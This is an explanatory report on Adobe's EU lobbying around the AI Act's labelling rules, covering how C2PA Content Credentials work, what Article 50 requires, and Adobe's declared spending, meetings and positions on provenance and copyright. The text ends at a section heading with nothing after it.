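# Adobe's EU lobbying on the AI Act, content provenance and C2PA labelling

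## What are Content Credentials, and what does EU law require?

Adobe is an American software company that sells tools for making and editing images, video and documents, including Creative Cloud, Acrobat and the AI image generator Firefly. It helped found the two groups behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a digital file came from and how it has changed since. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies that supply generative AI to mark what their systems produce. These marking rules apply to Adobe as a seller of AI tools, and they may also create demand for a technology it has promoted for years.

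The older of the two groups is the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership body that Adobe co-founded in 2019 to promote provenance tools, which show who or what made a piece of content and how. In its reporting under the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, Adobe says the CAI has more than 5,500 members. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic launched in February 2021. When C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 of the standard on 26 January 2022, an Adobe scientist chaired its technical working group and a Microsoft manager chaired the coalition. Anyone may implement the standard, and the CAI gives away open-source software for doing so. There is no obvious licence fee to collect, so any commercial advantage for Adobe presumably comes from having its products ready early.

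Uptake is harder to measure. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with "live applications" of Content Credentials, but does not explain how it counted them or estimate how many of the images people see each day carry a record.

### Following one image

When an image generator that supports the C2PA standard creates an image, it also writes a record called a manifest. According to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), a manifest contains assertions (statements about the image), a claim that connects those assertions to whoever signs them, and the signature itself. Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other uses a hash to tie the manifest to that particular file.

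A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the data in a file. The same data always give the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The generator computes the hash of the harbour picture and stores it in the record. The hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the picture, compute a new hash and put it in a new record.

That is why the record needs a signature. The signer's software computes it from the record using the signer's private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the record hasn't changed since. To find out whose key it is, they rely on a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organisation that checks identities) vouches that the public key belongs to a named holder. Web browsers use the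 same type of certificate to check websites. Signed PDFs also use it, and Adobe keeps its own list of approved authorities for them. C2PA maintains a separate trust list for Content Credentials, and an authority has to meet C2PA's certificate policy to be listed.

When someone opens the picture in software that reads Content Credentials, the software looks up the authority on the trust list, checks the signature with the public key, and computes the hash again to compare it with the stored one. If all three checks pass, the software shows the image's history. The record stops being valid when the certificate expires, unless the generator also fetched a time-stamp from a trusted service to show that the file and the record both existed at a particular moment.

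The designer then brightens the sky and adds a boat. An editing program that supports the standard writes a new signed record, which lists the earlier version as an "ingredient" and includes the result of checking that version's own record. Each edit made this way adds to the file's history. A program without C2PA support changes the data without adding a record, so the old hash no longer matches and the check fails, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. A broken credential is therefore evidence that the file changed, but only very weak evidence of fraud.

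### When a platform strips the record

The designer posts the harbour picture on a social network. The network shrinks and compresses it and saves a new copy, and may drop the metadata (the descriptive information stored in the file), including the credential. C2PA itself writes that platforms without support for the standard "routinely" remove or corrupt credentials. Storing the record on a server instead does not solve the problem, because the shrunken copy has different data and so a different hash.

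C2PA's remedy gives the image a second link to its record, one that survives such handling. One option is a watermark, an invisible signal that software hides in the picture. In the C2PA scheme, it needs to carry only an identifier. Checking software reads the identifier, sends it to an online repository that holds a copy of the manifest, and gets the record back. The other option is a fingerprint, which adds nothing to the picture. Software computes it from the picture's appearance, so it stays nearly the same after resizing or compression, whereas a hash changes completely if one pixel changes. The software can then search a repository for records with a similar fingerprint.

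Both methods fail if nobody stored the manifest in a repository. Each repository's operator sets its own policies on privacy and on managing entries, and in September 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how software should locate the right look-up service without a central directory. Fingerprint searches return near matches, which may be the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. A recovered record also proves less than one that arrived intact. It describes the file the designer signed, but the copy on the screen no longer matches the hash, so the viewer has to judge by eye whether the network merely shrank the harbour or someone also painted out a ship.

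Adobe describes Content Credentials as a combination of all three techniques (cryptographic metadata, fingerprinting and watermarking) that will "travel with the digital content wherever it goes". But the standard makes the watermark and the fingerprint optional, so a tool can produce a valid credential that disappears the first time the content is uploaded.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential establishes who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The signer may well be the software maker rather than the user. C2PA says explicitly that its credentials do not judge whether the recorded history is true. A photograph of a staged scene or a printed fake will pass every check. So will a record signed with a stolen key or a compromised tool, at least until the authority revokes the certificate. C2PA opened a conformance programme in 2025 partly to deal with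 such misuse. Products must meet security requirements to join its public list, and the certificate records the security level they reached.

A missing credential also does not show that a human made the image. The scheme is voluntary, many tools do not use it, and platforms remove records from files that once had them.

Most of this account is based on C2PA's own description of its system. The coalition has not asked for an independent review of its specifications, but it cites two public assessments, one by the US standards institute NIST and one by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies.

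### Article 50: marks for machines, labels for people

The AI Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system. Adobe is the provider of Firefly, and an advertising agency that uses Firefly to make a campaign is a deployer.

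Article 50(2) covers providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which carries the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026. Their technical solutions must pass four tests, "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the tests roughly as follows.

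| Test | What the solution must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Effective | Detect the provider's marks and let people tell its AI output from other content |
| Reliable | Identify AI output accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system produces |
| Robust | Keep doing so after common alterations and deliberate attacks |
| Interoperable | Work across different systems and companies, whichever marking technique each one uses |

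These definitions set no threshold for passing. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), published before the guidelines, objected that none of the four criteria had an operational definition. That objection still partly holds, because a provider cannot tell from the table what share of compressed images its detector must recognise. Methods that do well on one criterion can also do poorly on another. An intact signed record is precise and any compatible program can read it, but it does poorly on robustness, as the harbour picture showed. A watermark survives more handling, but software currently has to check each company's watermarking system separately. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that no existing technical solution meets all four criteria.

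The law does not require a particular technology. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists watermarks, metadata identifications, cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity, logging methods and fingerprints among the possible techniques, which can be used alone or in combination. Content Credentials draw on several of these. A European Commission study of image and video marking (2026) reviews Content Credentials as one metadata-based approach, alongside cryptographic signatures and watermarks.

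The European Commission accepts that provenance methods can serve for compliance with Article 50(2). Providers only have to mark that AI generated or manipulated the file, though a Content Credential can also hold a full history of the content. The guidelines advise against processing information about the creator for the purpose of marking, while a Content Credential may include the creator's name. They accept "less robust metadata markings" only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle. An ordinary image generator's pictures go straight onto the internet, so it seems to need something more robust than the metadata in a Content Credential.

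Besides marking content, a provider must ensure that people who come across it can detect the mark and get a human-readable result. Under the guidelines, detection tools should preferably be publicly available and industry-standard, and ideally run on the user's own device. Where no such standard exists, as with watermarks at this early stage, a provider may for now use its own detector or a shared one, as long as it works with other providers' tools.

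The marking duty has exceptions that matter to companies that sell editing software. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission treats red-eye removal, noise reduction, minor cropping, small colour corrections and filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio as exempt. Replacing a face requires a mark, and so does removing or inserting a person or object in a way that changes what the picture means. One program can do all of these things, so whether a mark is required depends on the edit, and some edits will need a judgement. For example, brightening a sky is exempt, but extreme lightening that changes the message of a picture is not.

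Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that looks or sounds like an existing person, thing, place, organisation or event, and that somebody would wrongly take to be genuine or true. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds that deployers cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark for these disclosures. People must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool. A private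 individual who posts a deepfake for non-professional reasons has no labelling duty, although the company that supplied the generator must still have marked the file.

The AI Act places no duty on a social network that merely carries other people's content, because the network is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission can only "strongly" encourage it to preserve the marks, even though platforms are the most likely to strip a credential. Very large platforms do have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

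The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules in Article 50(2). This extension, set out in the new Article 111(4), has now expired and never covered deployers' labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies may use a voluntary Labelling Code, published in June 2026, to show that they comply.

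### Copyright and the training opt-out

The Act also regulates the content used to train general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Point (1)(c) of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs. Point (1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the template for that summary is mandatory, whereas the code of practice that accompanied it in July 2025 is voluntary.

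The opt-out is older than the AI Act. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, and AI developers rely on it for training. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply where a rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. By default, a developer may use an illustrator's work from the open web until the illustrator objects, and after that it needs authorisation. For online content, the objection has to be machine-readable. According to IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*, metadata or a website's terms and conditions can qualify, but most of the crawlers that collect training data do not process terms and conditions. Metadata can be lost, as with the harbour picture, and an objection stored in it is then lost too.

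Under *Recital 106*, the copyright-policy duty applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before Article 50. Sorena's compliance guide, *GPAI and foundation model obligations*, notes that providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

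## What has Adobe declared about its EU lobbying?

Adobe joined the EU Transparency Register on 1 July 2013, almost eight years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The register is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy declare their lobbying costs, staff and subjects. Registration is voluntary, but commissioners and their private offices, called cabinets, may meet only registered lobbyists.

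Adobe is registered under the name of a subsidiary, Adobe Systems Benelux (number 575371411483-96). The register allows one entry per corporate group, so this one should cover the whole company's EU lobbying, including any by staff in the United States. The figures below come from LobbyFacts' *Adobe Systems Benelux bvba*, a copy of the entry as it stood on 26 April 2024. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run the LobbyFacts website, which republishes the register and keeps its old versions, errors included. Adobe's costs in that copy cover December 2022 to November 2023. Companies must update their entries every 12 months, so the current entry should hold newer figures, but the older year is still useful because it covers all but the last days of the final negotiations on the AI Act.

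### Costs and staff

For that year, Adobe declared lobbying costs of €200,000 to €299,999. It listed two lobbyists, one in Germany and one in France, who each spent about half their time on EU affairs. They count as one full-time equivalent in the register. Adobe said other staff might occasionally help. Neither lobbyist held a pass to the European Parliament, although Adobe staff had held passes at various times between 2013 and 2020.

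Adobe also declared that it paid €100,000 to €199,999 to nove, a public affairs consultancy in Brussels. The consultancy's own entry for 2023, in LobbyFacts' *NOVE*, gives the same band and lists the AI Act, the Copyright Directive and the Digital Services Act among the laws it worked on for Adobe. Only one of nove's clients paid in a higher band. Google, which paid in a lower one, also used nove for the AI Act and the Copyright Directive. All 24 of nove's lobbyists had Parliament passes, so Adobe's own lack of passes is a poor measure of its access to members there.

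Adobe's declared total includes the consultancy's fee. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* require a company to add up its spending on staff, offices, campaigns, travel, consultants and a share of its trade association dues, then pick the band that fits the sum. Because both the total and the fee are declared as bands, Adobe's spending on everything except nove could be anywhere from €1 (if the total was €200,000 and nove received €199,999) to €199,999 (if the total was €299,999 and nove received €100,000). The low end is absurd, since Adobe also had to pay the equivalent of one full-time lobbyist, but the declared figures alone do not exclude it. Nove's share of the total could be anything from a third to nearly all.

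Bands also hide changes over time. Adobe's entry would look the same if its spending rose by half, from €200,000 to €299,999, but would move up a band at €300,000.

Adobe also doesn't have to divide the money by subject. It listed 15 areas of EU policy, including electronic signatures, web accessibility, artificial intelligence and copyright reform, so the entry doesn't show what it spent on AI labelling. The rules also don't count some contacts as lobbying, including a company's answers when an EU institution directly asks it for facts or expertise. That exclusion could matter for Adobe because its staff help write a technical standard that officials may ask them to explain.

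### Meetings with the European Commission

LobbyFacts lists 17 meetings between Adobe and senior people at the European Commission from 30 March 2015 to 25 October 2023. One of them, with the head of the Commission's digital department on 3 April 2019, is listed twice, which leaves 16. Of the six meetings in 2015 and 2016, one was introductory and the others dealt with data protection, technical standards and the transfer of personal data to the United States. AI first appears in a subject line in October 2018 and is in every later one except that of a "technical discussion on disinformation" in June 2020. In total, nine of the 16 meetings concerned AI.

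| Date | Whom Adobe met | Declared subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2018 | Cabinet of Andrus Ansip, vice-president for the digital single market | Artificial intelligence |
| 3 April 2019 | Roberto Viola, director-general of the digital department | AI and digital priorities for the next mandate |
| 3 April 2019 | Cabinet of Věra Jourová, justice commissioner | Data protection law and AI |
| 25 February 2020 | Cabinet of Ursula von der Leyen, Commission president | How Europe can make the most of AI |
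| 19 November 2020 | Věra Jourová, by then vice-president for values and transparency | Disinformation and AI |
| 24 November 2020 | Cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president for digital policy | Artificial intelligence |
| 8 June 2023 | Cabinet of Margrethe Vestager | AI Act |
| 25 October 2023 | Cabinet of Ursula von der Leyen | AI |
| 25 October 2023 | Cabinet of Věra Jourová | AI Act |

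Adobe's 2023 meetings took place before the text of the AI Act was settled. On 8 June, six days before Parliament adopted its negotiating position, Adobe met Werner Stengg of Vestager's cabinet. On 25 October, about six weeks before the negotiators reached a political agreement, it met Anthony Whelan of von der Leyen's cabinet and, separately, Stengg, whom the Commission now listed under Jourová.

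The Commission recorded other lobbyists at Adobe's meetings of 24 November 2020 and 8 June 2023. The consultancy nove lists both meetings with the same subject and official, so it probably took part, though its other clients also had an interest in AI. The two October meetings appear only under Adobe's name.

No subject line mentions provenance, Content Credentials or copyright. This is weak evidence about what people discussed, because most of the subject lines are only a few words long. A meeting on "Artificial intelligence Act" could have covered marking AI images, general-purpose models or another part of the law. Disinformation appears twice in the 2020 subject lines. Adobe usually offers provenance tools as a solution to disinformation, so provenance may well have come up in those meetings.

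The list also has no meetings between November 2020 and June 2023, a period in which the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act and Parliament and the member states began to amend it. Adobe may have had less to say to the Commission then, or it may have lobbied people whose meetings the list omits.

### Meetings that the list omits

Until December 2024, only commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The officials who draft laws usually rank lower. If Adobe's lobbyists met a head of unit in 2021 to discuss watermarks, the Commission did not have to disclose the meeting.

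The Commission then extended the duty to all its management staff, adding about 1,100 officials, according to *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025). Raphaël Kergueno works at Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group whose Integrity Watch website collects these records. In roughly the first four months of the new Commission, organisations held 5,813 published meetings, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. By late April 2026 the count had reached 27,523, more than in the whole of von der Leyen's first term, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026). Busier lobbying may explain some of that rise, but much of it must come from officials who previously didn't have to publish their meetings. Adobe's 16 published meetings are therefore a minimum for the years they cover. The copy from April 2024 also predates the drafting of the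 Labelling Code, so it doesn't cover Adobe's contacts in that period.

Members of the European Parliament publish their meetings separately, and all have had to since a reform that followed the Qatargate corruption scandal. They logged 63,518 meetings between June 2024 and late April 2026. But they may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and Kergueno notes that only slightly more than half of members consistently enter organisations under their registered names. An empty search result would be weak evidence that no meeting took place, because a search for "Adobe Systems Benelux" would miss a meeting logged as "Adobe", and a search for "Adobe" would miss one logged only under the name of a consultancy or trade association.

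### The German register

Adobe's German subsidiary files its own declaration in Germany's national register, which covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government. This lobbying is also relevant to EU law because German ministries help decide how the country votes in the Council. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Adobe Systems GmbH* (2026), the company spent €90,001 to €100,000 between December 2024 and November 2025. It declared one lobbyist and a quarter of a full-time equivalent, and said it did the work itself, in its own interest. This German band is €10,000 wide, a tenth of the width of the EU band.

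The German entry is also much more specific about what Adobe wanted. Its one declared project is the adoption of Content Credentials, a technology Adobe helped to create, as a "nutrition label" for digital content based on the C2PA standard. The subsidiary had already declared the same project in May 2024, in the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Adobe Systems GmbH* (2024). Adobe describes talks with ministries, the Chancellery and members of parliament about conditions for AI, disinformation and consumer protection, among other things. The nearest equivalents in its EU entry are broad headings such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Disinformation", and a short note about amendments on deepfakes.

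Adding the German sum to the EU one would be a mistake. The most recent German figure covers a period two years later. The same costs could also appear in both registers, because one of Adobe's two EU lobbyists works from Germany and the German subsidiary lists EU legislation among its interests.

The two declarations don't seem to measure costs the same way either. For December 2022 to December 2023, almost the same period as the EU figure, the subsidiary declared €100,001 to €110,000 for its quarter of a full-time equivalent. At that rate, a full-time lobbyist would cost more than €400,000 a year. Yet in the EU entry, all costs apart from nove, including one full-time equivalent, came to €199,999 at most. Adobe may have included costs in Germany that it did not have in Brussels, or it may have estimated costs differently. Neither entry has a breakdown that would show which.

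### Trade associations

Companies also lobby through associations, which can argue for a member's position without naming the member. Adobe's EU entry lists five: BSA (business software), ITI Europe (information technology), IAB Europe (online advertising), and the German and British technology associations Bitkom and techUK. On its memberships page, Adobe says it pays $875,000 a year to BSA, $300,000 to ITI's parent organisation, and $75,000 or less to most of the other groups. It also says it takes an active role in most of them, by serving on the board or taking part in committees, working groups or meetings.

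The payment to BSA alone is well over twice the top of Adobe's declared EU band, but it covers worldwide membership and services other than lobbying, so it is not an EU lobbying cost. Adobe says all but three of the associations that report their lobbying spending to it spend less than 25% of members' dues on lobbying. If that applies to both BSA and ITI, they spend less than $293,750 of Adobe's money on lobbying each year, and only part of that in Brussels. The associations may also define lobbying more narrowly than the EU, which includes position papers, events and research meant to influence policy.

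The €200,000 to €299,999 that Adobe declared should already include some of these dues. Under EU Transparency Register rules, members should count the proportion of their dues that matches the association's lobbying work. If an association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, its members declare 60% of what they pay. Even 10% of Adobe's BSA and ITI dues would be $117,500, roughly half of the most it can have spent on everything except nove. Adobe does not publish the proportion it used.

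Adobe also says that in 2025 its policy teams did not ask any of these associations to create legislation. That is a narrow assurance, because much lobbying consists of trying to change bills that others have written. Adobe's disclosure page for its own lobbying links to the US Senate and House databases, but not to the EU or German registers.

### How Adobe compares with other companies

Adobe spends far less on EU lobbying than the largest technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported in October 2025 that Meta had declared €10 million, and Apple and Microsoft €7 million each. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) put Amazon at €9 million and Apple at €8 million by May 2026. Meta's €10 million is 33 to 50 times what Adobe declared, although Adobe's figure is about two years older and its spending may have risen since.

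Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) puts the digital industry's total spending on EU lobbying at €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. Adobe's share of the 2023 total was between 0.18% and 0.27%. Most registered organisations are small. TechCentral.ie (2025) counts 733 organisations behind the 2025 total, an average of about €206,000 each. The ten largest spenders account for €49 million of that total, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually*, and without them the average falls to about €141,000. Adobe's 2023 spending would therefore put it somewhat above the typical digital lobbyist of 2025.

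Adobe relied heavily on outside help, with at least a third of its declared spending going to nove. Apple's consultancy contracts (€2.3 million) also make up about a third of its total, while Meta's (€1.5 million) make up 15%. Adobe had far fewer meetings with senior Commission officials than either company, with 16 in more than eight years. MacRumors reports that Apple had 29 and Meta 27 in the first half of 2025 alone. Part of that difference may come from the wider publication rules that applied by 2025.

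These comparisons depend on what companies choose to declare. The register's staff check entries and can remove a company that breaks the rules, but they cannot fine it. After Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025, the staff found that nine business lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. Over-reporting involved more money. Of about €47.7 million in corrections, €2.45 million were increases, and the rest came from lower figures and deleted entries.

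LobbyControl looks for suspicious entries by comparing a company's declared lobbying costs with its staff and offices. It considers the €100,000 to €199,999 declared by the airline KLM too low for three full-time equivalents and a Brussels office. Adobe declared more than KLM, with only one full-time equivalent and a London address for its EU office, so its figure looks plausible by this rough test. The test cannot show whether Adobe counted all the time its engineers and American executives spent on EU policy.

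## What has Adobe asked for on labelling and copyright?

In its public EU documents, Adobe supports transparency rules for AI-generated content and urges other companies to adopt Content Credentials, but it says little about what the law should require. Adobe made its detailed proposals to lawmakers in the United States and Australia. They cover which files AI tools should mark, what platforms should do with the marks, and how artists should be able to keep their work out of AI training. Adobe may have asked for something different in Brussels.

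### Submissions to EU institutions

The April 2024 copy of Adobe's EU register entry on LobbyFacts lists three written submissions, all from 2020. In June Adobe responded to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy paper that preceded the AI Act. In September it responded to consultations on the Digital Services Act and the European Democracy Action Plan, a programme to protect elections and counter disinformation.

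The entry does not summarise any of them. Adobe's response to the White Paper does not appear to be public. The software association BSA, to which Adobe belongs, published a response (BSA, 2020), but it does not show whether Adobe raised provenance separately.

Adobe also says it supported amendments on deepfakes in INGE, the European Parliament's special committee on foreign interference. It doesn't identify the amendments, so they could have concerned labels, technical marks, bans or something else. Adobe's whole declaration on the AI Act is "Active bilateral engagements on AI Act". Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, wrote in *Adobe on Fighting To Restore Trust Online* in 2024 that the company had been "honored to advise" on several policies, including the AI Act, but he did not say what the advice was.

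Neither Adobe feedback on the 2021 AI Act proposal nor an Adobe response to the 2025 consultation on Article 50 appears to be public. Adobe may not have submitted either. It could also have answered the consultation anonymously, because respondents could choose to have their names removed before publication, according to CADE's *European Commission launches public consultation on AI transparency guidelines* (2025).

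Adobe's associations were more open about what they wanted. In its answer to that consultation, BSA (2025) asked for flexible marking methods and recognition of the limits of current marking and detection technology. The following summer, BSA, ITI (another of Adobe's associations) and two other technology groups wrote to the Commission about its draft guidelines on Article 50. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), they argued that one marking method should be enough for lower-risk output and that combining several would be disproportionate. They also wanted the Labelling Code to stay voluntary in practice and asked the Commission not to let regulators treat it as a minimum standard.

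Rao sat on BSA's board in 2024 and had previously chaired it, so Adobe had a say in the association. But the letter doesn't identify individual members' views, and its argument about multiple marks is in some tension with how Adobe promotes Content Credentials, as a combination of techniques. Adobe might still oppose a law requiring everyone to use several methods, but it doesn't seem to have said so publicly.

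Adobe's German subsidiary has declared the implementation of Content Credentials as a project in the Bundestag Lobbyregister. This is the closest Adobe has come to publishing a legislative request in Europe. The entry names no law that the subsidiary wants to change, and no position paper accompanies it. "Implementation" could mean a legal duty, an official recommendation, or ministries using the technology for their own pictures.

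### Voluntary codes and pledges

Adobe states what it wants most clearly in its reports under the EU-backed Disinformation Code, which it signed in June 2022. Signatories to Commitment 20 of the code promise to give users tools for checking where digital content came from and how it has changed. Adobe signed up to two measures under this commitment, one calling for technical solutions such as open provenance standards and the other for support of global standards bodies. Both measures name C2PA as an example.

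In its report on the 2024 European elections, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Adobe wrote that it was "grateful" for the commitments on provenance and C2PA, and encouraged all relevant signatories to join it in adopting them. It repeated the request in its *Report March 2025* and *Report March 2026*.

Adobe also states a more ambitious goal in the 2026 report. It wants international standards organisations to adopt C2PA's work as "the leading industry standard for digital content provenance". Adobe therefore favours a particular labelling technology, but it addressed this wish to standards bodies and other companies, and did not ask the EU to make C2PA compulsory.

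In September 2024 Adobe joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges the Commission created for companies preparing for the AI Act. More than 100 companies signed at the start, according to TVBEurope's *Adobe, Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft sign up to EU's AI Pact pledge*. The core commitments include adopting a strategy for governing AI and listing the company's potentially high-risk systems, and the other pledges include labelling deepfakes. In its March 2025 report, Adobe said that by joining it was "reiterating our support for the transparency requirements under the EU AI Act". The Act was already in force when Adobe joined, so this is evidence that Adobe accepted the final text, but it doesn't show what Adobe asked for during the negotiations.

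Adobe had made a similar promise in February 2024, when it and 19 other technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They agreed to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The accord gave both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark as examples, so it did not favour Adobe's preferred method.

Adobe is not on the European Commission's (2026) list of the Labelling Code's 266 signatories, dated 18 November 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed. The section for providers is open to companies that supply generative AI or marking tools, and Adobe supplies both. Its absence does not necessarily mean that it objects to the code, since companies can comply with Article 50 in other ways, but it is surprising because Adobe has repeatedly urged others to join a different code on provenance.

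### A model rule for the United States

Adobe gave US state legislators a much more specific proposal. *Provenance*, a slide deck by Katie Brooke, who works on public policy at Adobe, set out what different companies should do. The slides were for the National Conference of State Legislatures and apparently date from 2025.

| Company | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI tool provider, for wholly generated content | Apply provenance data |
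| AI tool provider, for modified content | Apply provenance data, or give users a tool to attach it |
| Maker of a camera or phone | Let users attach provenance data in the capture app |
| Large online platform | Keep the provenance data in uploaded files and give users a way to see it |

If the harbour picture came straight from an image generator, the generator would have to mark it. If the designer then used an AI editing tool to add a boat, the toolmaker could mark the new version or let the designer decide. A designer who wanted to deceive people could leave it unmarked. The proposal is therefore much stricter about fully synthetic pictures than about altered photographs, which can be just as misleading.

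Brooke describes Content Credentials as "opt-in technology", which seems to conflict with automatic marking. She is most likely referring to the creator's personal information, because she says that identity should always be optional and that creators choose whether to include details such as date and location. With automatic marking, someone who generates a picture would have no choice about the AI mark.

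It's also unclear how far Adobe wanted legislators to go. Brooke suggests that governments should drive the use of Content Credentials by "encouraging" AI developers, platforms and device makers, which could mean anything from public statements to legislation. Adobe was firmer in 2023, when Rao told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should require any product or platform that receives provenance metadata to preserve and display it (Rao 2023, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*). The requirement in the later slides applies only to large platforms, which would have to offer "a way to access" the data rather than display it. Either requirement would fill the gap that Article 50 leaves for social networks.

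In Australia, Adobe put more emphasis on avoiding new laws. In a submission on the country's cultural policy, it argued that Content Credentials could show a file's origin and history "without requiring new legislation for every format".

### AI training and copyright

Adobe's EU documents contain almost nothing on AI and copyright. Adobe lists "Copyright reform" among the subjects of its EU lobbying but gives no position on it. It also does not appear to have made a public statement on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or the code's copyright chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Adobe. Adobe may not consider Firefly a general-purpose model, which would give it little reason to sign, although Black Forest Labs, which also makes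 image generators, did sign.

Adobe has offered artists a way to attach a training opt-out to their work. In October 2024 Adobe (2024) announced Adobe Content Authenticity, a free web app for adding Content Credentials to files. An illustrator can use it to add her name and social media links to a poster, along with a "Generative AI Training and Usage Preference". With this preference, she can ask that AI models supporting the system not train on the poster or otherwise use it. Adobe told the Australian government that the metadata is "screenshot-proof" and that Adobe itself respects these tags.

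But the tag doesn't stop anyone from copying the poster. It works only if an AI developer's software looks for it and the developer chooses to obey it. No large AI company had agreed to do so when Adobe announced the app, according to *Adobe to offer free app to help with creator attribution*. The tag could have more effect in the EU, because the Copyright Directive gives machine-readable opt-outs legal force, but whether Adobe's tag qualifies is a separate legal question.

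Adobe had already promoted this approach in Washington. In his 2023 answers, Rao asked government and industry to support a "Do Not Train" tag that would let artists opt out of AI training. An opt-out requires artists to find and mark their files, and leaves developers free to seek other grounds for using unmarked ones. Rao also asked for access to training data "whether it is through fair use or other means". Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission. He said larger datasets make AI more accurate and less biased, and cited the EU among several jurisdictions that had recently created exceptions for text and data mining.

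Adobe may have gone further in a filing to the US Copyright Office later that year. In a post on Adobe's community forum, *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), an angry customer wrote that Adobe had argued that training on copyrighted works without permission should count as fair use. This paraphrase is weak evidence of the filing's exact argument, but it is compatible with what Rao told the Senate.

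Rao also opposed detailed disclosure of training data. He suggested that companies should have to name any recognised datasets they used, or describe the types of data, rather than list every work. He argued that a complete list would be difficult because some models combine many datasets or keep learning from users. He also advised Congress to regulate AI by its use rather than apply the same standards to everything classed as "general purpose". Rao was talking about US policy, but the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, so his advice is probably the best public clue to what Adobe thought of those duties.

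The stronger rights Adobe has asked for mostly concern imitation. Rao proposed a federal right for artists to sue people who intentionally use AI to impersonate their work or style for commercial gain. Adobe backed a US bill with a similar aim in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need in the age of AI* (June 2026), and again recommended Content Credentials as a way to state preferences about AI training. In its Australian submission, Adobe said that such a right "does not regulate training data". It also asked for legal protection for general-purpose AI tools and platforms, with a procedure for taking down infringing copies.

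Adobe also wants artists who use AI tools to be able to copyright work to which they contributed meaningful human expression. It told Australia that there should be no fixed percentage test for the human contribution. Adobe's legal chief, Louise Pentland, has said existing copyright law can cover AI with clearer guidance, according to TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection*.

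Adobe promises to train its own models on licensed data. In 2023 Rao said Adobe had trained the first Firefly model on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock, its image library, along with openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Elsewhere in the same answers he said "only" Adobe Stock images, which leaves out the other two sources. He gave a commercial reason for the choice, namely that it reduced the risk of copyright claims while the law was unsettled. The promise doesn't cover everything Adobe sells, because some of its products use other companies' models, according to an Adobe brochure for business customers.

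### Do these positions serve Adobe's own business?

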